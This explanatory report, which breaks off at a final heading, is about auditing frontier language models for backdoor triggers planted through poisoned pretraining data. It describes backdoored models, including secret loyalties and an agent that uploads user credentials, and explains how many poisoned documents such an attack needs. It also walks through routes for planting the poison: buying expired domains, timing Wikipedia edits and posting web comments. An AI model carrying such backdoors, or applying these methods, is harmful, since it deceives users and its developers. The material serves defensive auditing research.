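# Detecting Deliberately Planted Triggers in a Frontier Model's Pretraining Data

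## What is a planted trigger, and what must an auditor establish?

A planted trigger is a cue that someone has deliberately taught a language model to react to. The model behaves normally until the cue appears in its input, and then does something its owner did not ask for. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model still answers Lima. Khilar then poisons a fraction of the training examples so that they open with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and end in agreement with whatever the user suggested. After this training, the model still answers Lima to the original question, but answers Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before it. Someone who tested the model on ordinary questions could discover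 the phrase only by guessing it.

The phrase is the trigger and the false agreement is the payload. The model has learned a backdoor, which is a rule to produce the payload when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise.

Khilar's models are small, but the larger worry is about frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses this loose term for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Such a model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Quartz ledger:" becomes four tokens, namely "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The model's weights, which Microsoft describes as "large tables of numbers", hold what it has learned. Training adjusts those numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can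 contain trillions of tokens and comes mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant or agent, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on rewards.

A poisoned document is a text that someone places in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The poisoning rate is the share of the data made up of such texts, and it can differ depending on whether one counts documents or tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put 250 poisoned documents into the training data of a model with 13 billion parameters. These documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

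Poisoning does not require a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) also planted biases without one, such as a preference for one brand of printer, that affected every user who asked. Attackers add a trigger to hide the payload. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) points out that random sampling easily exposes a payload that fires on every input.

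### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the definition in one formula. Let x be the input, y the output, T the trigger, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y when it receives x. A backdoored model follows two distributions:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), otherwise

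The target is a distribution because the payload need not be one fixed sentence. It may be insecure code, for example, which can take many forms. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these models sleeper agents, after earlier experiments in which such backdoors survived safety training.

Two rates measure how closely a real model fits the formula. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered prompts on which it appears. Both are needed because a model that always produced the payload would have a 100% attack success rate but no backdoor. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports both rates for a small news classifier with a planted trigger, which makes it file any article ending in the word "flag" under sport. The attack success rate was 100% and the false trigger rate was 0.95%.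 Before the tampering, the same classifier had a false trigger rate of 0.70%, because any classifier sometimes mistakes other news for sport.

The formula looks as if T had to be a string, and often it is. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, include looser kinds:

- A fixed string: the token "pls" before or after the request.
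- A stated context: the phrase "the year is 2027", where normal prompts have 2026.
- A semantic class: the poisoned examples mention "POTUS Joe" or "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and "Joe Biden" then sets off the payload although that exact name never occurs in the training data.
- A style: the user writes in Gen-Z slang.
- A subject: the conversation turns to a particular famous person, with no special wording.

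Semantic triggers are a problem for corpus searches, because the string that activates the trained model may not appear in the text that planted the behavior. Some triggers are not contained in a single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

So "x contains T" is better read as "x belongs to some set of inputs", and the set the model learns may be wider than the planter intended. When Bullwinkel and colleagues broke up a five-token trigger, a single token from it still set off the payload about half the time in their smallest model. An auditor may therefore not need the whole phrase.

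The broader term "planted disposition" covers any conditional tendency that someone instils on purpose, including those with no fixed trigger or payload. The most discussed example is the secret loyalty, a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user showed extreme views that would benefit that politician. The payload appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not. Lamerton and Roger place fixed-trigger backdoors and secret loyalties on one spectrum, according to how general the behaviour is.

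### Three separate claims

The sentence "this model has a trigger planted in its pretraining data" bundles together three claims:

1. The corpus contained poisoned text.
2. The model learned a backdoor from that text.
3. The backdoor is still active in the model as released.

Poisoned text in a corpus does not always create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size they tried, but with 100 they saw no successful attack. An auditor who found those 100 documents would have found a sabotage attempt that failed.

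A model can also learn a backdoor and then lose it. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German on a cue. The cue worked almost perfectly at first, but its success rate declined as training continued on clean text. Zhang and colleagues post-trained poisoned models and found that a backdoor that produced gibberish survived, in some models working on every triggered prompt. A backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers did not make the finished models measurably less safe, but its trigger still changed their output, often into incoherent text. An auditor must therefore specify the payload when calling a backdoor active.

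The stage of training at which a model is tested also matters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the payload seldom appeared right after pretraining, because the base model had not yet learned the deployed agent's chat format. After post-training, one trigger worked in about 92% of cases (counting a case as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload) and another in 10 to 14%. A clean result on the base model would have been misleading about the first trigger.

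Conversely, an active backdoor does not prove that the pretraining corpus was poisoned. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, lists fine-tuning and instruction data among the places where poison can enter, and direct changes to the weights as a separate route. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" backdoor came in through fine-tuning. A language model wrote the "flag" backdoor of Wang and colleagues directly into the classifier's weights, altering 0.02% of them. Searching the pretraining corpus would not reveal the origin of either backdoor.

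The claim about learning is the hardest to establish because it is causal. The direct test is to retrain the same model without the suspect documents and see whether the backdoor disappears. Hughes and colleagues did something close to this by training a matched clean model for every configuration, which was feasible because they were fine-tuning existing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so in practice an auditor will have to argue from smaller experiments, or from copies of the model saved during training if the developer kept them.

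### Who could plant a trigger, and what the auditor can see

The weakest planter is an outsider who publishes text on the web and hopes that a developer collects it. Zhang and colleagues assume this person can write documents but does not know the model's design, cannot choose when the documents appear in training, and takes no part in post-training.

A data supplier has more direct access to the training data. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate those firms, though they add that there has been less research on how practical this is. An insider at the developer may be able to alter datasets or weights directly, and may delete the poisoned data afterwards, as Hughes and colleagues observe of attackers in general. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes control of training data from control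 of the model itself. An insider may have both, while an outsider has at most a little control of the data.

The developer itself can plant a trigger, and it has full control over training and over the documents that describe it. An auditor looking for an outside attacker can treat the developer's records as evidence from a cooperative source, but an auditor who suspects the developer must first find out whether those records are genuine. There may also be no culprit at the developer, since, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, someone can include poisoned data in a training set by accident.

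An auditor's access determines what they can check. NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system, from black-box (minimal knowledge) to white-box (full knowledge, including the weights), and the same terms can describe auditors. Neither term covers access to the training data, which matters as much as access to the model when the auditor is looking for a planted trigger.

| The auditor has | New possibilities | Claims within reach |
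|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | A backdoor is active now |
| The weights | Run the model without limits, examine its internal activity, compare it with other models | The same, plus clues to training text the model has memorised |
| The weights and part of the corpus | Search those documents for poison | Poisoned text was present in that part; nothing about the rest |
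| Full training records | Trace data to its source, test saved copies, repeat parts of the training | All three, if the records are complete and true |

The last row depends on provenance, the record of where the data came from and what was done to it before training. The middle rows describe most published work, though the methods differ in what they assume the auditor has or knows. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the auditor has only the model files. Hughes and colleagues also assume knowledge of the behaviour the auditor fears. Khilar's method needs a clean reference model, a comparable model that the auditor trusts to contain no backdoor, and uses the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. This is reasonable when the worry is that the backdoor was added during fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pretraining corpus, the base model may contain the backdoor too, and subtracting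 one model from the other could remove what the auditor is looking for.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

An auditor who has a candidate trigger can check it easily by running fresh prompts with and without the trigger in front and comparing the outputs. Khilar estimates that an auditor who had the word "ledger" could confirm the backdoor in minutes. Finding a trigger without a candidate is much harder. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10^18 four-token strings. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. Trying every string is therefore impractical, but clever methods shrink the search enormously, and loose triggers shrink it further.

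Finding a backdoor is usually much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose a search gives a positive result with probability d when the model has a backdoor and with probability f when it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds that the model is backdoored by d/f, and a negative result multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). If d is 50% and f is 1%, a positive result raises the odds fiftyfold, while a negative result roughly halves them. For a negative result to cut the odds fiftyfold, the search would have to catch about 98% of backdoors.

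For a frontier model, nobody knows d, the probability that a search finds a backdoor that is present. Researchers estimate it on test models with a known implanted behaviour, and the estimate applies only to backdoors that resemble that behaviour. The probability can also be zero, in which case a failed search doesn't change the odds that the model has a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger questioned their secretly loyal models at five levels of auditor knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the third, the auditor also knew what condition activates the loyalty, but not whom it served. Five standard questioning techniques detected nothing in any of the models at the three lowest levels.

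An auditor who finds a suspected trigger must also be careful, because f is not zero either. Many models will drop their safeguards in response to some contrived input that nobody planted, known as a jailbreak, and a search for misbehaviour easily finds these. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, three automated search methods produced generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Trigger recovery, in the strict sense, means finding an input that both sets off the behaviour and matches what the planter used. Researchers can check the match on a test model because they planted the trigger themselves. An auditor of a released model doesn't know what was planted, if anything, and has to make the case indirectly, for instance by showing that the input has no such effect on a clean reference model.

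## Can an outsider get text into a pretraining corpus?

Most research on poisoning starts with the poisoned documents already in the training data. An outsider first has to get them there, and past the cleaning that developers do before training. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect. One exploits web addresses that change owners, and the other exploits the way Wikipedia publishes its text. Later work has looked at public comments, a less certain route that is open on far more websites.

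### Expired domains

Some datasets are too large, or carry too much legal risk, to publish whole. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses, and users download the content from those addresses. The content can change after a maintainer lists an address and before someone downloads from it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap "split-view poisoning" because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

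The simplest way to control the content is to buy the domain, which anyone can do once its owner stops renewing it. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets, all of them lists of images with captions or names, and found that expired domains hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images. Not every expired domain is for sale, but $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its approximately 400 million captioned images. New datasets were exposed too, because some domains lapsed while the data was still being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, less than $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it.

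Buying a domain lets an attacker alter only the copies of a dataset that people download afterwards. To find out whether people still download these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each one and logged the requests, returning an error message so that nobody received altered content. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, looking for domains with both a new owner and altered images. They found only a domain speculator who was serving adverts.

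These figures are for images and don't transfer directly to a language model's pretraining corpus. Open text corpora draw almost entirely on Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the web pages themselves. Developers get the archived copy, so changing a page after it was crawled has no effect on what they download. Someone who bought an expired domain could still serve new text to the next crawl, but that text would have to pass the same filters as any other page.

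The obvious fix for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. The maintainer publishes a hash beside each address, and the downloader discards any file that doesn't match. This blocks the attack completely but also discards a lot of good data, because websites resize and re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker could craft a different image that still matches.

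The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this was true of every large dataset of the previous decade. Six of the ten datasets have since added hashes, and the most popular download tool can now check them, although the maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional. Three datasets released after the paper had no hashes. Hashes also help only if the download script checks them. Two of the older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them.

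### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers train on the periodic snapshots that Wikipedia publishes, because Wikipedia does not let crawlers collect its live site. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the revert keeps the vandalism permanently. An attacker can therefore edit a page just before its snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

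The attacker's chances depend on how well they can predict when the snapshot will reach an article, and on how long a bad edit stays up. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia in 2022, a snapshot took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order. They could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. The attacker has to make the edit before the snapshot reaches the article, but if they make it too early, editors will probably revert it first. Allowing for both risks, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

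Wikipedias in most other languages were more exposed. Across the 35 languages that could be analysed, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias finish their snapshots sooner and at a steadier pace, which makes the timing easier to predict.

Carlini and colleagues worked from 18 months of public edit records and made no edits themselves. They identified reversions by the words editors use to describe them. They expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. These restrictions matter less for a small attack. At a 6.5% success rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 timed edits, and they point out that an attacker could try the same article more than once.

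They proposed two countermeasures. One is to snapshot the articles in random order. Editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the snapshot reached each article at a random moment in a 24-hour period, a bad edit would be missing from it about 90% of the time. The other is to hold the finished snapshot before releasing it and apply any reversions trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

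Both proposals depend on somebody noticing the edit. An attacker could choose neglected articles or languages with few moderators, or use many accounts to restore the text whenever someone reverts it. Some changes might also look valid to a human reader and still affect a model, and no waiting period would help with those.

Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since changed the snapshots for other reasons. It stopped its mid-month snapshots in January 2026, leaving one a month, and began to replace part of the old system (Wikimedia, 2026). The new exports draw on a stored table of page content (Wikimedia, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*), so the timings from 2022 may not apply to them. However, the old system still produces the standard file of current articles,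 and Wikimedia had no plan to remove it. Its notes on the change contain nothing about a random order or a waiting period.

Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the hashes that come with the new exports. A developer can use them to confirm that a file is the one Wikimedia published. They don't protect against frontrunning, because if the snapshot included a bad edit, the hash was computed from a file that contains it.

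### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia is now a small part of most corpora. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies an outsider who plants text on ordinary websites where anyone can leave a comment. The outsider doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, so they comment on many.

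They estimate the chance that a page from the crawl ends up in the corpus with the outsider's text on it, as a product of three stages:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

In the first stage, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the second, they replaced those comments with short question-and-answer texts and ran the tool that extracts plain text from web pages. The tool removes menus and other clutter, and sometimes comments too, but it kept 71.9% of the planted texts.

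The third stage is the filtering that Dolma 3's developers used. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. Language filters then kept 40.4% of what remained, and a classifier trained to recognise good writing kept 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% overall. The filters discard most pages whoever wrote the comments, so this low survival rate is not evidence of a strong defence against planted text. Pages with their original comments survived at 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not find significant. Their attempts to tailor the planted text to the filters did not significantly improve its survival either.

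The rates for the three stages multiply to about 0.13% (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which does not match its own stage rates. Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed about 250 documents. At a rate of 0.13%, getting that many included would take about 186,000 crawled pages. The outsider could post on only about 6,300 of these, because the rest would have no comments. Graf and colleagues consider this volume within reach of automated commenting.

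The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on the live web. They altered stored copies of pages, and separately posted comments to test sites on their own machines to confirm that such text reaches the extracted page. All the pages in their sample had already been crawled, but a real commenter would not know which pages the next crawl will visit. Moderators and spam filters might also delete a comment before the crawler arrives. In a larger count, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If only those pages were usable, and they survived at the same rate as the others, the chance of inclusion would fall to 0.03%, and 250 documents would correspond to about 820,000 crawled pages.

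Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. However, the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of documents in the finished corpus. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap, because filtering makes the corpus much smaller than the crawl. A more serious problem is that 0.13% is an upper limit, reached only if an attacker plants a comment on every page that has comments. It should be compared with the part of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which would be about 0.004% of Dolma 3 using Carlini and colleagues' figure of 6.5%.

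Graf and colleagues also looked at adverts, which anyone can buy and which appear on millions of sites. They found more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, but none contained a text advert. About 93% were empty placeholders, because adverts load only when the page's code runs, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it. When they reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does, most of the adverts appeared in separate frames that text extraction cannot read. A small share of slots contained readable text, but no advertiser had written it.

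### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. This turns out to matter a great deal for fixed-string triggers. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia:

| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share of documents that kept it |
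|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful request with a trigger, then a harmful answer | The trigger string | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product beats its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, so rewriting mostly separated them from the trigger. A model trained on the rewritten documents might learn something harmful, but few of those documents would contain the pairing of trigger and harmful answer that creates a backdoor. If a developer rewrote every page, an outsider would need about 2.8 million crawled pages, instead of 186,000, to get 250 documents with the trigger string intact.

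Claims survive paraphrasing because it is supposed to preserve meaning. Triggers that are topics or situations might survive for the same reason, but Graf and colleagues tested only strings. They then trained small models on planted claims, and post-training removed most of the effect in the larger ones.

### Unwanted text that has already got in

There is also evidence from the live web, although it does not involve triggers. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed bad text to crawlers. Poison Fountain serves fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense to waste their time. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far the output of such tools spread.

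They checked eight sites that people on Reddit had named as running these tools. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of them, most from the Nepenthes maze and only 14 from Poison Fountain. It stored nothing from the other five. One of those blocked AI crawlers, and another showed its text only to browsers that run code. The tools' developers ran all three successful sites, so there is little sign yet that text from ordinary users of the tools is reaching the archive.

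A page captured by Common Crawl must still pass a corpus's filters to be included. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a large public pretraining corpus, for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured in 2025, and found one. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had kept 3% of archived Nepenthes pages, which predicts about one of the 36. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers can estimate inclusion reasonably well by running stored pages through a copy of the filters, as Graf and colleagues did.

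How much gets through depends heavily on whose filters the text meets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through reconstructions of the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines, all of which start from Common Crawl. These are the shares that survived:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
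| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, and C4 and DCLM treat it almost the same as real documentation. FineWeb's filters keep more of the imitation than of the real text. The outcome depends on format, such as the proportion of words that contain letters. None of the pipelines removed Poison Fountain text because it was false.

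Code gets through filtering even more easily. The filters for StarCoder2, a code model, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, even though about two-thirds of the Poison Fountain samples that the researchers inspected by hand contained a real defect. The test assumes that someone uploads the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's data comes from there and not from web crawls.

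In the test most relevant to triggers, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues took three previously published sets of poisoned examples with known effects on models and ran each example through the filters alongside its clean original. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned versions survived more often. An auditor should therefore give very little weight to an assurance that the corpus went through standard quality filtering.

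### What to check in the corpus record

Governments have begun to ask for better assurances than that. In May 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released *AI Data Security*, joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. CPO Magazine reports that it covers both split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and advises organisations to get models only from providers that can formally certify the integrity of their data. To test such a certificate, an auditor would need different records for each type of poisoning.

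For data downloaded from a list of URLs, the record should give the date of the listing, the date of the download and a hash from the time of the listing. The auditor should also ask whether the download software checked the hashes and discarded what failed. A hash that the developer made after downloading can help prove which data went into training, but it would match even if the content had been poisoned before the download. If nobody kept the original hashes, registration records can still show which domains changed owners between the listing and the download.

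For Wikipedia, the auditor needs to know exactly which snapshot the developer used. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the auditor should be able to search the snapshot for text that editors removed shortly afterwards. That search would find a typical frontrunning attack, but it would miss any edit that looked good enough that nobody reverted it. Non-English snapshots deserve particular attention because many of them were much more exposed.

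For other web pages, each document should come with its address and crawl time. Searching for copies of known poison will not work against a tool like Poison Fountain, which writes new text for every visitor. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could confirm where the Nepenthes page in FineWeb came from because its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. An auditor could also start from a list of sites known to serve poison and look for their addresses in the corpus.

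A page's web address alone won't reveal a planted comment, because the comment may sit under a genuine article on a respectable site. Most pipelines treat the whole page as one document. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately during extraction, marking pages that let people post without an account, and comparing each page with earlier crawls to see what users have added. If the developer did none of this, the auditor would have to check the stored web pages, since the plain text may no longer show which parts were comments.

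If a developer rewrote its data, the auditor needs both versions. The auditor can search the rewritten text for what the model might have learned, since the model was trained on that version. But a trigger string may appear only in the original, which would be evidence of an attempt that probably failed.

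## How many poisoned documents does it take?

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, for example, let their attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently is 20 training tokens per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers in the model's weights). Under this rule, developers train a model with twenty times the parameters on twenty times the text, so the attacker must supply twenty times the poison.

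Earlier studies did not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the number and the percentage always changed together. Wan and colleagues (2023) showed that 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples could give arbitrary phrases a negative meaning, and Bowen and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its corpus grew.

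### The pretraining runs

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size, with between 6 billion and 260 billion training tokens. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the corpus and trained three models at each of these counts, for a total of 72.

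Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. This taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure without any post-training. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but the attack never succeeded with 100. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in small and large models, especially with 500 documents.

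The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table gives this as a share of each corpus, along with the number of such documents a planter would need to reach a 0.1% share. The last row gives the same figures for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), though nobody has tested 250 documents at that scale.

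| Training run | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Llama 3, for comparison | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

### Changing the mixture and the order

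Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested further variations on Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published training checkpoints. They resumed training from the halfway checkpoint and added poisoned examples that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how often batches contained poisoned examples and what share of those batches was poisoned. The attack success rate depended largely on the total number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and the amount of clean text between them made little difference.

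The model needed more poisoned examples when they filled more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, so crowding many examples into one update wastes them, but they have not tested this. An outsider's documents would usually be spread thinly through the corpus, which seems to reduce the number needed.

One experiment tested whether it matters when the poison appears in training. It took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from just before the end, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held equal, all three learned the backdoor within about four batches. The last copy was no harder to poison than the first, although it had trained on about four times as much clean text. Four batches contain about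 4,100 examples, far more than 250, so the number required depends on the payload and on how densely the poison is packed into batches.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

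They had a program search for simple formulas that fit these results. For Llama it found

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about three to the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so it is risky to extrapolate from this one to larger datasets.

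The order of the data mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Poisoned examples worked best when scattered through the dataset. Putting them at the start mostly failed, because later training on clean examples removed the backdoor. Putting them at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but not if the learning rate had shrunk by then. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The number needed therefore depends on the training settings, even though it stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

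Two later fine-tuning studies also found thresholds, but at very different counts. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) used about the simplest payload possible, the one-word reply "Sure". The attack took about 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 examples and whether the model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to upload its user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 runs, no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would make up 49% of it. *SilentCall* varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it is a weaker test of whether dataset size matters.

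Near the threshold, the attack's success varied widely by chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained on the same data mixture four times with different random seeds, and the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The runs ended with almost the same training loss, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

### Why would the count matter more than the percentage?

Nobody has established the reason. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. This may be part of the answer, but it cannot explain why poisoning a model of fixed size took no more documents when its training corpus grew fourfold.

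Another possibility is that clean text does almost nothing to undo the rule, because a rare trigger string hardly ever appears in training without the payload. This is conjecture, but it fits the results above.

Clean text may even help the planter. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one no longer in use. The model then took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, while the persona remained rare with other users. The attack still needed enough poisoned examples. In a second model, the same approach produced the persona 77.3% of the time with 600 poisoned examples but only 7.7% with 100.

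Clarke and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples alone do not establish whether the odd behavior goes with the trigger or with the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, resolve this ambiguity. Unrelated text did not have this effect, and most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any given trigger, so it is unclear how much this matters in pretraining. Still, an auditor who trains a small model on only the suspect documents could see no effect and wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

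Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical account based on a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. Let π be the poisoned share of the data and α the strength of the trigger, or how far it shifts an input. If the neuron cannot adapt its internal features to the data, the attack's success depends on πα², so the required trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can adapt them, success depends on πα⁴, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must therefore be about three times as strong if the neuron can adapt its features, and ten times as strong if it cannot. They found that adaptation gave the attacker the same advantage in small image classifiers. The poisoned share still matters in both cases, so the theory explains why dilution protects less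 than expected, but not why it would provide no protection. It is also unclear what α would be for a trigger made of words.

The percentage does matter for other kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) did not test backdoors, but corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. A few hundred documents are too small a share to noticeably harm a model's general quality. On standard tests, one of Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia models scored within about one percentage point of the original.

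### How far does the result reach?

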